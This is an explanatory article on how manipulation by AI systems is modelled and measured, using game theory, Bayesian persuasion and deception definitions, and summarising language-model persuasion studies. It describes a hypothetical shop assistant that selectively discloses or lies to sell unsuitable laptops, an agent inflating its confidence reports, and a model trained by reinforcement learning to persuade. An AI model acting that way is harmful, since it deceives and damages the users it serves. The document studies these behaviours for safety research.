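# Manipulation by AI systems: how influence over another agent is modelled, measured and judged

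## Influence over another agent's state

AI safety research on manipulation concerns AI systems that change what a person or another AI system believes, wants or does by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning. These include chatbots, recommender systems that choose what appears in a feed, and software agents that negotiate with one another. People can use such systems for fraud or propaganda, but much of the research deals with systems that manipulate without being instructed to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a system trained to maximize clicks, watch time or approval may earn more of them by manipulating the people who supply them.

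Researchers disagree about what manipulation is, but their definitions share the idea of one agent, the influencer, whose actions change the state of another, the target. The target's state is whatever determines its choices: its beliefs, preferences, emotions, incentives and way of learning. Game theory offers the most exact vocabulary for describing why an influencer would want to change that state.

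### Players, payoffs and beliefs

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. A game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number expressing how much the player values that outcome. A strategy is a full plan of moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who lose sight of each other while hunting a stag. Each can stay with the stag, which takes two to catch, or go for a hare, which either can catch alone. A hunter gets 2 if both stay with the stag, 1 for going for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone.

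A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. The stag hunt has two equilibria that don't involve choosing at random: both hunters go for the stag, or both go for hares.

Which of the two outcomes the hunters reach depends on what they believe. If a hunter thinks her partner will stay with the stag with probability p, she expects 2p from staying and 1 from the hare, so she stays if p is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty about what the other players will do from uncertainty about what they are thinking, and a hunter has both kinds. Suppose one hunter, who will stay with the stag whatever happens, shouts across the valley and raises her partner's p from 0.4 to 0.6. The partner then stays, and the shouter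 gets 2 instead of 0. The shout has this effect by changing only the partner's belief, while the stag, the hares and the payoffs stay the same.

Signalling games treat sending a message as a move in the game. *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) presents a version in which a sender observes the state of the world and picks a message. A receiver sees the message but not the state, and picks an action. Both players' payoffs can depend on the state, the message and the action. When the players' interests agree, the game has some equilibria in which messages carry information and others in which they carry none.

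Under the theory, when interests conflict, an ideally rational receiver knows what the sender wants and discounts the message accordingly, so an ideally rational sender would seldom bother to mislead. Franke and van Rooij regard this as plainly at odds with the evidence. They argue that successful manipulators exploit weaknesses in their targets, who may reason only a step or two ahead, not know all the options, or respond to the way someone frames a choice.

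### Moves that act on a player

A game can include manipulation only if its rules let a move change a player as well as the world the players share. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) allows for this by extending a standard model of an agent that acts over time on incomplete information. In the extended model, a state of the game consists of the physical situation and a description of the other agent, which can include that agent's beliefs and preferences. Payoffs may depend on both parts, so an agent could value the other agent's being in a certain state for its own sake. However, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical part will matter.

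"A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings" assumes that no action directly changes another agent's beliefs or preferences, which it calls the "Model Non-manipulability Assumption". An agent's beliefs change only when it observes something. In the paper's main example, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and each can listen for growls or open a door. When one agent opens a door, the door creaks, and the other agent hears which door it was with 90% accuracy. Opening a door therefore acts on the physical world and, through the creak, can also change the other agent's beliefs. The assumption fits influence through conversation well, but editing a language model's weights would violate it.

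Torres (2021), in *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games*, uses the term "manipulation game" for a game in which players affect a shared physical situation and exchange information to try to influence one another, in pursuit of their own, often hidden, goals. Torres distinguishes a move's physical effects from its effects on what each player can observe and on what each player believes. One move can have several of these effects. For example, someone fleeing may leave a door open so that her pursuer concludes she ran through it.

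In his worked example, set in an army, Aisha has hidden an artefact in the common room of Bo Yang's squad and needs the room empty to get it back. She tells their commander, Chinira, that an approaching enemy squad includes a spirit and that a ritual in a certain book works against it, but she doesn't mention that the report comes from an unreliable source. Chinira decides to fetch the book herself and asks Aisha to tell Bo Yang to stay in the garrison. Aisha passes on the request and names the unreliable source to Bo Yang, but she doesn't explain how Chinira reached her decision. Bo Yang already thinks Chinira is selfish, so he concludes that she wants the glory for herself. He marches out to fight, leaving the barracks empty for days.

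Aisha's payoff depends on the room, the room depends on Bo Yang's choice, and his choice depends on what he believes about Chinira. Any player whose payoff depends on someone else's state has a reason to influence that state. The same structure appears in *The Confidence Game* (2026), where an AI agent reports how confident it is in its work and a user decides whether to delegate a task to it. By inflating its report, the agent can win the task now but lose its reputation later. A language model placed in the agent's role, with access to well-calibrated confidence scores, inflated heavily. In situations where the equilibrium is full inflation, a value of 1, it averaged 0.716. It fell short mainly because it underestimated the user's readiness to delegate.

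### Manipulation as misreporting

Game theorists also use "manipulation" in a different sense, which comes from voting theory. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, studied voters who secure an outcome they prefer by misrepresenting their preferences. Suppose four voters back candidate A, four back B, and one prefers C, then B, then A. If the chair breaks ties in favour of A, the ninth voter can make B win instead of A by voting for B rather than honestly for C. Gibbard proved that if a scheme leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three outcomes and lets no single voter dictate the outcome, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting. A bidder in an auction misreports in the same sense when she offers less than the item is worth to her. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word as a neutral technical term but gives reasons why the practice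 can be undesirable.

This works without changing anyone's mind, since the ninth voter affects only the count of ballots. The two senses overlap when the rule itself involves guessing what someone is like. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator that infers each person's profile from past choices and sets an incentive to match. Someone who already prefers the sustainable option may imitate a different profile to get a better offer, even if this sometimes means choosing against her own taste. She misreports by influencing the regulator's estimate of her. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar idea in machine learning, "strategic manipulation", in which people adjust their behaviour to get a better result from a deployed system. The worry about AI manipulation is mostly about systems influencing people instead.

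### Desired-state influence

For example, a shop's AI assistant might advise customers on whether to buy the more expensive of two laptops. The more expensive one suits 30% of customers, but no customer can tell in advance whether he is one of them. A customer buys it if he is at least 50% sure that it suits him. The assistant's payoff is 1 if he buys it, whether or not it suits him, and 0 otherwise.

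The 50% threshold follows from the customer's payoffs. He gets 1 if he buys a laptop that suits him or passes over one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. If he believes with probability p that the laptop suits him, his expected payoff is p from buying and 1 − p from passing. These are equal at p = 50%, and he is assumed to buy in that case. The numbers come from a courtroom example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts at 50% or more, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge who hears nothing further always acquits. Likewise, if the assistant stays silent, every customer still thinks the laptop is 30% likely to suit him, so nobody buys. If every customer learns whether the laptop suits him, 30% buy.

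No canonical formula exists for influence of the kind the assistant might exert. A workable definition can borrow its parts from published ones. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, study the ability of one agent to steer another's behaviour, strategically and deliberately, towards an intended outcome, and they measure the effect by comparison with runs in which nobody told the first agent to exert undue influence. Torres contributes the move aimed at another player's beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues the extension to mental states in general. The definition then has four parts:

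- a set of states that the target could be in (for a customer, every degree of belief from 0 to 1);
- a subset G of those states that the influencer wants (a belief of 0.5 or more);
- an act a that makes G likelier than a baseline act b would, so that P(G | a) > P(G | b);
- the influencer's choosing a for that reason.

An act that meets these conditions is desired-state influence. Two of the parts are harder to pin down than they look.

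Measured influence depends partly on the baseline. An assistant that tells every customer the truth raises the probability of G from 0 to 0.3 compared with silence, but has no effect compared with full honesty. Carroll and colleagues reject the simplest baseline, how people were at the start, because people change anyway and many of the changes are good. For example, a news feed that keeps someone informed changes his beliefs daily. The alternative is to estimate how people would have changed without the system. For a recommender, however, "without" could mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform, and each gives a different result.

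The phrase "for that reason" excludes an assistant that reads the same specification sheet to everyone because the law requires it, even if the sheet happens to sell laptops. We can ask a person about their motives, though the answer may be unreliable. For a machine, Carroll and colleagues suggest watching whether, when circumstances change, the system adjusts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence on someone. If it does, that influence looks planned.

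### Why the definition is too wide

Someone who flags down a driver because the bridge ahead has collapsed meets all four conditions. So does every competent teacher. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, make the point in mathematics, though their purpose was to organise a field. In machine teaching, a teacher already knows which model θ* the learner should end up with, and searches for training data that will produce it. The teacher minimises

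(distance between the learner's model and θ*) + η × (cost of the data),

where η sets how much the cost matters and the learner's model is whatever its learning procedure makes of the data. Zhu and colleagues apply this to a geologist who picks rock samples so that students learn to tell igneous from sedimentary. They apply it equally to an attacker who sends specially designed emails to a spam filter so that it learns to let certain spam through. The attacker, they write, "plays the role of the teacher". What differs is the target model and the cost. The geologist economises on samples, while an attacker who alters training data keeps the alterations small to avoid detection.

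Honesty does not cleanly separate teaching from manipulation in this setting. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a line y = θx but always shrinks its estimate of θ towards zero. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the strength of the shrinkage is 1. Given the correct point (1, 2), the learner estimates a slope of 1, but given the false point (1, 4), it estimates the true slope of 2. The teacher has used a false example to exploit a known flaw in the learner, and has left it with a true belief.

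Franke and van Rooij deliberately define manipulation broadly, counting any purpose-driven influence, even when the target benefits. Others have proposed, as a precaution, treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. The system's whole purpose is to change what students believe, and a student can ask for exactly that. Their objection seems to rule out the precautionary proposal as a definition, though an engineer might still want to monitor every system that intentionally influences people.

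Influence must therefore meet some further condition to count as manipulation, and in recent work on language models that condition concerns the target's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires that the influencer deliberately circumvent or depreciate the target's capacity to reason. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, also requires that the influence be covert. Philosophers have several competing accounts of what the condition should be.

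### Kinds of influence

The more familiar kinds of influence act on different parts of the target's state. The shop's assistant can use all of them.

| Kind | Part of the state | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Beliefs, through reasons the target can inspect and reject | Showing test results for the programs the customer uses |
| Deception | Beliefs, which become false or less accurate | Saying that the cheaper laptop cannot run those programs when it can |
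| Coercion | Incentives, through threatened or imposed costs | Refusing to release the customer's old laptop from repair unless he buys |
| Nudging | Attention and habit, through the way options appear | Placing the dearer laptop in the basket by default |

Rational persuasion and deception act on the same part of an agent's state, so knowing which part an influence acts on is not enough to judge whether it is acceptable. Papers also use these terms differently. Smith and colleagues use "persuasion" for argument, framing and social pressure, and list deception as a separate capability. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

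Coercion is easier to distinguish because it leaves the target's reasoning intact. The customer who wants his old laptop back understands his situation and picks the one tolerable option. AI agents can be coerced too. Smith and colleagues note that an AI agent depends on finishing its task, on its tools and on its performance scores, all of which another agent can threaten. Incentives also work without threats. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) analyses very large populations of learning agents and shows how a designer can lead them to any chosen pattern of behaviour by adding to the rewards they already earn, even without knowing how their environment works. This is almost purely desired-state influence, and it need not involve false beliefs.

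Nudging is the most disputed entry. By the usual definition, it leaves prices and the range of options unchanged. It works because people tend to stay with the default, so changing the default on organ-donor forms shifts registrations a great deal. Critics have long called such techniques manipulative because they bypass deliberation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also bypass deliberation, and may tell a smoker nothing new, but Carroll and colleagues do not find them clearly manipulative. A rule that condemned all influence except argument would also be too broad.

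## Influence by choosing which truths to tell

An influencer can change a target's beliefs without lying. The shop's assistant, for example, could publish a rule for which customers it will advise to buy the expensive laptop, follow that rule, and still sell twice as many as it would by telling every customer everything it knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayesian persuasion, after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which the target applies without error.

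As in a signalling game, the influencer is the sender and the target is the receiver. Here, though, the sender first commits to a rule for choosing the message the receiver will hear in each possible state of the world. The rule may include chance, so the same state may produce different messages. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message, revises her belief and acts. The sender cannot pay or threaten her, and he cannot distort or hide a result once he has it, so he influences her only through his choice of rule.

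### How the assistant sells to 60%

In a group of 100 customers, the expensive laptop suits 30, and the assistant knows which ones. Each customer knows only the odds, and buys if the laptop is at least 50% likely to suit them. As before, the assistant sells no laptops if it says nothing, and 30 if it tells each customer whether the laptop suits them.

Now suppose it recommends the laptop to all 30 customers whom it suits and to a random 30 of the other 70, which is 3 in 7 of them. The remaining 40 get no recommendation. A customer who gets one can work out how likely it is that the laptop suits him:

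P(suits | recommended) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

A customer who gets a recommendation is just sure enough to buy. The 40 customers without one know that the laptop doesn't suit them, so they don't buy it. The assistant sells 60 laptops, half of them to people who should not have bought one.

None of these customers has reasoned badly. Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that beliefs formed by Bayes' rule should be well calibrated, and theirs are. The buyers think there is a 50% chance that the laptop suits them, and it suits half of them. But on average the advice doesn't help customers. With no advice, everyone passes and 70 in 100 choose correctly. Under the assistant's rule, 40 correctly pass and 30 correctly buy, so the total is still 70. The advice helps 30 customers and harms 30, so only the shop benefits overall.

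The assistant can sell at most 60 laptops, because the customers' beliefs must average to the 30% they started from. Here 40% of customers end up at 0 and 60% at 0.5, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In any group of customers who are correctly 50% sure that the laptop suits them, it suits half. It suits only 30 customers in total, so such a group can have at most 60 people. In general, if customers start at probability p and buy at t or above, with p below t, the largest fraction who will buy is p/t. If customers had to be 75% sure before buying, the assistant could sell at most 40 laptops.

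Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging is the only limit that correct updating imposes. Any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief can be produced by some rule. The sender therefore has to choose the best spread, and a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief shows how much that spread can achieve. In the laptop example, the payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. If a string is stretched tightly over the top of the graph, its height at the starting belief is the most the sender can get. At the laptop's starting belief of 0.3, that height is 0.6. The sender gains by persuading whenever the string lies above the graph at the starting belief.

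A sender's best rule typically leaves the receiver at the point of indifference, as it does these buyers. If they were surer than they needed to be, the assistant could recommend the laptop to a few more people whom it doesn't suit. This also makes the scheme fragile, because even a little more evidence would help a buyer choose better. A customer who can get a second opinion is much harder to exploit, and the assistant would have to account for that opinion in its rule.

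Sometimes the sender's best choice is to disclose everything or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician who wants the best policy for society. The lobbyist does best by paying for either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely his own preferred policy follows the best one. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the studies' intended audience isn't fully rational, lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or real payoffs differ from those in the model.

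### Without commitment

The 60% depends on customers knowing the rule and trusting the assistant to follow it. Some institutions make this realistic. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials before they enrol anyone, and schools publish their grading policies. A seller who deals with many customers may also keep to a rule to protect its reputation. An AI assistant that treats thousands of customers alike might come close if somebody measured and published how often its recommendations were right, although the shop could still replace the assistant at short notice.

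In cheap talk, the sender makes no commitment, sending a message doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff, and nobody can verify what the message says. If some message led customers to buy, the assistant would send it to all 100. The message would then carry no information, so customers would still be only 30% sure and wouldn't buy. The assistant therefore sells no laptops in equilibrium, and it would do better if it could commit to not lying.

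The laptop example is extreme because the assistant wants the sale whatever the truth is. When interests conflict only partly, some information gets through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender then in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth.

For example, suppose customers' needs are spread evenly from 0, a basic machine, to 1, the most powerful one. Each customer wants a machine that matches their need, while the assistant, which knows the need, wants to sell them one that is 0.1 more powerful. Customers can't trust an exact figure, because if they did, the assistant would add 0.1 to it. But the assistant can credibly report whether a need is above or below 0.3. A customer who hears "below" buys a machine at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" buys at 0.65.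 If a customer's need is exactly 0.3, the assistant would like to sell 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers to sell 0.15 to anyone below 0.3 and 0.65 to anyone above, so it has no reason to misreport. With a gap of 0.1 between what the assistant and the customer want, the assistant can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. Three ranges require a gap below 1/12, and at a gap of 1/4 or more, its messages can't tell customers anything about their needs.

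Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that full honesty is an equilibrium when sender and receiver want the same thing. When one's gain is always the other's loss, talking makes neither better off than exchanging meaningless messages would. But a sender who can commit in advance to what he will reveal may reveal less as his interests move closer to the receiver's, because he needs less information to sway her.

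### When silence is informative

Another family of models, called "verifiable disclosure", lets the sender withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two extremes of a continuum. Suppose the assistant can show a customer a genuine compatibility report or nothing. It will show every report that favours the laptop, so a customer who sees no report can conclude that his was unfavourable. Thirty customers therefore buy, as they would under full disclosure, even though the assistant doesn't have to disclose anything.

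The same reasoning works with many grades of quality. The seller of the best product shows its grade, so buyers assume that a silent seller has at most the second best. The seller of the second best then wants to show its grade too, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A buyer who reasons this way asks which charts the salesman did not show. Franke and van Rooij describe this attitude as assuming the worst about whatever the sender has left out, and credit it to Milgrom and Roberts.

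This protects the buyer only if he knows that the seller has the information and the seller can't choose what to find out. Kamenica describes a variant in which the sender publicly decides how much he will learn, and may then withhold what he learns but not lie about it. The outcomes are the same as with full commitment. The shop could therefore replace its precise compatibility report with a crude quiz that flags all 30 suitable customers and 3 in 7 of the others. It could then disclose every quiz result honestly and make 60 sales again.

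| What the assistant can do | Customers who buy | Customers who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0% | 70% |
| Talk freely, with no commitment (cheap talk) | 0% | 70% |
| Withhold reports but not forge them | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to the rule that sells most | 60% | 70% |

Real senders often fall between full commitment and none. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a country's leader designs an official report, but the central bank sometimes releases whatever message the leader wants instead, and the firm reading it can't tell which it has received. In the laptop example, suppose the assistant follows its published rule in only some conversations and recommends the laptop regardless in the rest. If it follows the rule in 60% of conversations, it can still sell to 60% of customers by being almost perfectly honest whenever the rule applies. If it follows the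 rule in 50%, a recommendation makes a customer at most 46% sure, and nobody buys. Sales drop abruptly to zero once the rule governs less than 4/7 of conversations, or about 57%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with full commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game. No form of communication could therefore persuade more than 60% of customers to buy if they reason correctly. If an assistant sold laptops to 80 of these 100 people, some of them must be making an error that helps it sell. In principle, this gives a test for influence that works through bad reasoning. But the test requires knowing what people believed beforehand and how sure they needed to be, and researchers seldom know either about a chatbot's users.

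### Can a rational target be manipulated?

Franke and van Rooij argue that under ideal conditions a rational listener can almost never be manipulated by selected truths, though they grant that true statements can mislead. In one example, a safe action is worth 2 in each of six equally likely states, and a risky action is worth −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 and 1. The risky action averages about 1.67, so a rational person plays safe. If an informant truthfully tells her that the last two states are not the case, the average rises to 2.5 and she switches. If the first state is the actual one, she ends up 3 worse off. But if she knows that the informant wants her to take the risk whatever the state is, she will wonder why he mentioned those two states and will not switch.

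Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that a sender can gain even when the receiver understands that he chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". The 60 laptops are an example.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's senders can bind themselves to a rule, while Franke and van Rooij's can't. In either case, a rational receiver cannot expect to end up worse off than if she had heard nothing, since she could always ignore the message, but she can end up much worse off than if she had heard everything the sender knew. The laptop customers, for example, do no better than if they had heard nothing, and 30 of them have the wrong machine.

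Whether to call this manipulation depends on the definition. The assistant's rule is clearly desired-state influence, and it counts as manipulation in Franke and van Rooij's broad sense. It does not meet a definition that requires the influencer to bypass the target's reasoning, because the scheme works only if customers reason well. But this assumes that customers know the rule. In an ordinary shop, a customer would take "I recommend this one" to mean that the laptop probably suits him, and an assistant that relied on this misunderstanding would be deceiving him.

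Strategic silence can also serve the public. Kamenica describes a model of police patrols that has the same structure as the laptop example. Suppose ten officers cover 100 miles of road, speeding on a mile is worth 1 to a driver, and the fine is 5. If the officers spread out at random, a driver expects to pay 0.5 per mile and speeds everywhere. If they always park in the same ten known places, he speeds on the other 90 miles. But if the police announce that all ten are somewhere on a particular 50 miles, the expected fine there rises to 1 per mile, and he slows down for half the road. The police withhold the officers' exact positions to change what drivers do, but it would be odd to object, so selective disclosure alone does not make influence wrongful.

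### Language models as senders

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to design a test. They took 475 claims from collections of human arguments and debates. One language model, the sender, argued for a claim, and another, the receiver, stated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Cheng and You define persuasion gain as the sender's expected payoff at the receiver's final belief minus that at the receiver's starting belief. In practice, this is the number of points the receiver moved towards the claim. The receiver in the main comparison was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

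| Sender | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The models achieved little in a single round but much more in conversation, and the strongest models improved the most. All of these models were released in early 2025 or before, so their ranking matters less than this overall pattern.

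Cheng and You also trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. They used persuasion gain as the reward, and the model's three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 after training. The model also did better against receivers not used in training, so what it learned was not specific to one model.

It is less clear that the models persuaded in the way the theory describes. Cheng and You report that stronger senders varied their messages more as a conversation went on, which they interpret as a sign of adaptive disclosure. However, they used how similar the messages were in meaning as a stand-in for how much information each one revealed, and a model can change its arguments from round to round without planning what to hold back.

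The size of the gains is a further reason for doubt. Suppose the receiver's stated position is its estimate of how much support the claim deserves, rounded to the nearest point. If it starts with sound beliefs and updates them correctly, its estimate cannot change on average, so any average gain must come from rounding. Rounding can add at most one point, half from rounding down at the start and half from rounding up at the end. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both moved the receiver by more than one point on average, so it was probably persuaded more easily than an ideal reasoner would be.

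A persuasion gain depends as much on how easily the receiver is persuaded as on the sender's skill, and other receivers were even easier to persuade. Against Mistral-7B, the untrained three-billion-parameter sender gained 1.21 points in a single round, five times DeepSeek-R1's gain against Llama-3.1-8B. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are imperfect stand-ins for rational receivers. They asked 45 people to review 149 of the transcripts, and they report that the receiver's changes of position were reasonable in direction and size, but this check covered only one pairing of sender and receiver.

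### Finding out what the target knows and wants

The shop's assistant knew its customers' starting belief and their threshold for buying. An agent trying to influence another often has to discover such things. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game called MindGames to test whether people and models do this. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others believe and want. Planning theory of mind means using that understanding to change someone's beliefs and so their behaviour.

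In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader cannot lie. The game's designers arranged the facts so that the target starts out preferring one of the other two proposals, and would prefer the other if it knew everything. To win, the persuader has to disclose two particular facts and withhold others.

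In one game, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target favours proposal C. The target dislikes fast development, so the persuader should reveal that A slows development and C speeds it up. If the persuader also reveals that proposal B slows development and increases public trust, which the target likes, the target will choose B.

The target was a program that Moore and colleagues call "naively rational". It always chose the best proposal given the information it had, and it answered truthfully when the persuader asked about its information or preferences, but it disclosed nothing unprompted. Unlike Milgrom's sceptical buyer, it drew no inferences from what the persuader left out. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences on screen in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" condition. A persuader who discloses facts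 at random wins at most 7.5% of the time, and Moore and colleagues used 10% as a generous estimate of chance.

The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o1-preview, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, won 78% of revealed games but did not significantly beat chance in hidden ones. The paper's figures for the model's hidden games are inconsistent and imply a win rate between 10% and 20%.

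The model failed mainly because it didn't ask questions. It disclosed about 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, and none of the models did so in more than 23%. Moore and colleagues then tested o1-preview on variants of the hidden game, with only 20 games each. It won 60% of games when they showed it an example of a successful game, and 80% when they made it choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing. Evidently it could use the answers once it was pushed to ask.

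### Persuading people without asking

A follow-up by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and replaced the program with people. In one experiment, human targets role-played a set of assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In another, targets acted on their own preferences, which Moore and colleagues had estimated from a survey. The table combines the results of both papers.

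| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o1-preview | about 10–20% | 78% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 failed against the program, as its predecessor had. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's preferences and knowledge. When this information was hidden and the targets were role-playing, o3 asked an average of 0.4 questions and disclosed 4.4 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and disclosed 1.9 facts.

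Moore and colleagues also worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the hidden role-playing games, o3's messages would have persuaded the program 2% of the time, but they persuaded people 51% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 2% and 34%. The human targets therefore responded mostly to something other than the precise selection of facts that the game was meant to reward.

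Part of the explanation is that people cooperate. Some volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader didn't need to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original favourite, while people may have been happy to go along with the persuader. Judged by the values assigned to them, the role-playing targets chose as well as the program or better in almost every game. The persuaders' successes are therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

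The experiment with real preferences left more room for other methods, since a persuader could also try to change what the target valued. In one conversation, o3 appeared to argue that tight safety controls often hide problems, presenting something the target wanted as a danger. The results are also less certain. Moore and colleagues dropped more than half of the games they collected, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences inferred from the survey, and the 94% comes from just 18 games. When they relax these exclusions, o3 keeps its advantage over people in the revealed condition, but its improvement from 43% to 94% is no longer statistically significant.

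Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't require planning with a theory of mind. Their experiments support this for ordinary conversation, where a fluent stream of relevant points can persuade without any attempt to find out what the listener thinks. The evidence is weaker for their claim that o3 lacks a causal understanding of minds. As they acknowledge, o3 could also have failed with the program because it had trouble planning over several steps or dealing with a partner that gives so little feedback. o1-preview did much better when the game made it choose between asking and disclosing, which suggests that habit was at least part of the problem, and newer models may ask more questions.

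A poor score on a theory-of-mind test is therefore little reassurance about a model's influence on people. The revealed condition may also be a better guide to some real products, because an assistant that remembers past conversations or can see a customer's profile already has much of the information that a persuader in the hidden condition has to ask for. When o3 tried to persuade the program, having that information on screen raised its success rate from 6% to 65%.

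## Influence by inducing false beliefs

Sales could not exceed 60 laptops because the customers judged their odds correctly. An influencer who can make people's beliefs false does not face this limit. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes between what someone says, what the listener comes to believe and what the listener then does. He calls the corresponding faults lying, deception and damage.

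### Lying, deception and damage

A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning to be false. The listener's reaction is irrelevant, so Sobel counts most ironic remarks as lies.

A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the listener closer to the truth. More exactly, message m is deceptive if, for some other message n that leaves the truth possible,

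belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth),

where p is less than 1. The listener ends up with the belief that n would have produced, diluted with error. When there are only two possibilities, this just means that m leaves the truth looking less likely than n would have.

A message is damaging if another message would have led the listener to a choice that was better for him. Each of the three can occur without the other two:

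- **Lying.** Referees always describe candidates as one grade better than they are, and employers always subtract a grade. The letters are false, but employers form accurate beliefs and hire the right people. Sobel calls this kind of lie "puffery".
- **Deception.** The expensive laptop suits a customer, and the assistant shows her half of the test results, all genuine. She is 60% sure that it suits her, when the full results would have made her certain. She buys it either way.
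- **Damage.** A laptop won't start because its charger has failed. The owner thinks the charger, the battery and the mainboard are equally likely causes, and the repair program can display only "not the battery" or "not the mainboard". Both messages are true, and both raise the probability of the charger from a third to a half. Neither belief is a diluted version of the other, so neither message is deceptive. But after "not the battery" she fears for the mainboard and throws the laptop away, while after "not the mainboard" she would have bought a new charger.

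Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, regardless of what the listener believed beforehand. Withholding information therefore counts as deception whenever the sender could have disclosed it credibly. By this standard, the scheme that sold 60 laptops deceives and damages the 30 buyers whom the laptop doesn't suit, even though they reason correctly. Without a recommendation, they would have known not to buy.

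Sobel grants that this broad notion of deception may include too much when there are more than two possibilities. He also offers a stricter version, in which the alternative message must move the listener's belief straight towards the truth. If a message is deceptive in this stricter sense and changes what a rational listener does, it always damages the listener.

### A customer who believes everything

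Now suppose that customers take every recommendation at face value. Sobel calls a listener "credulous" who updates as if the literal meaning of each message were true. The assistant tells all 100 customers that the expensive laptop suits them. They all become certain of it and buy that laptop, but it is the right choice for only 30 of them. With no advice, 70 would have chosen correctly.

The laptops, the odds and the payoffs are the same as before, and the assistant doesn't need to commit to a rule. The only difference from the cheap-talk version, where recommending the laptop to everyone sold nothing, is how customers interpret a recommendation. Customers are now credulous and assume that the assistant never recommends the laptop to someone it doesn't suit. If it recommends the laptop to everyone, every customer becomes certain that the laptop suits them, so their beliefs average 100% instead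 of the 30% they started from.

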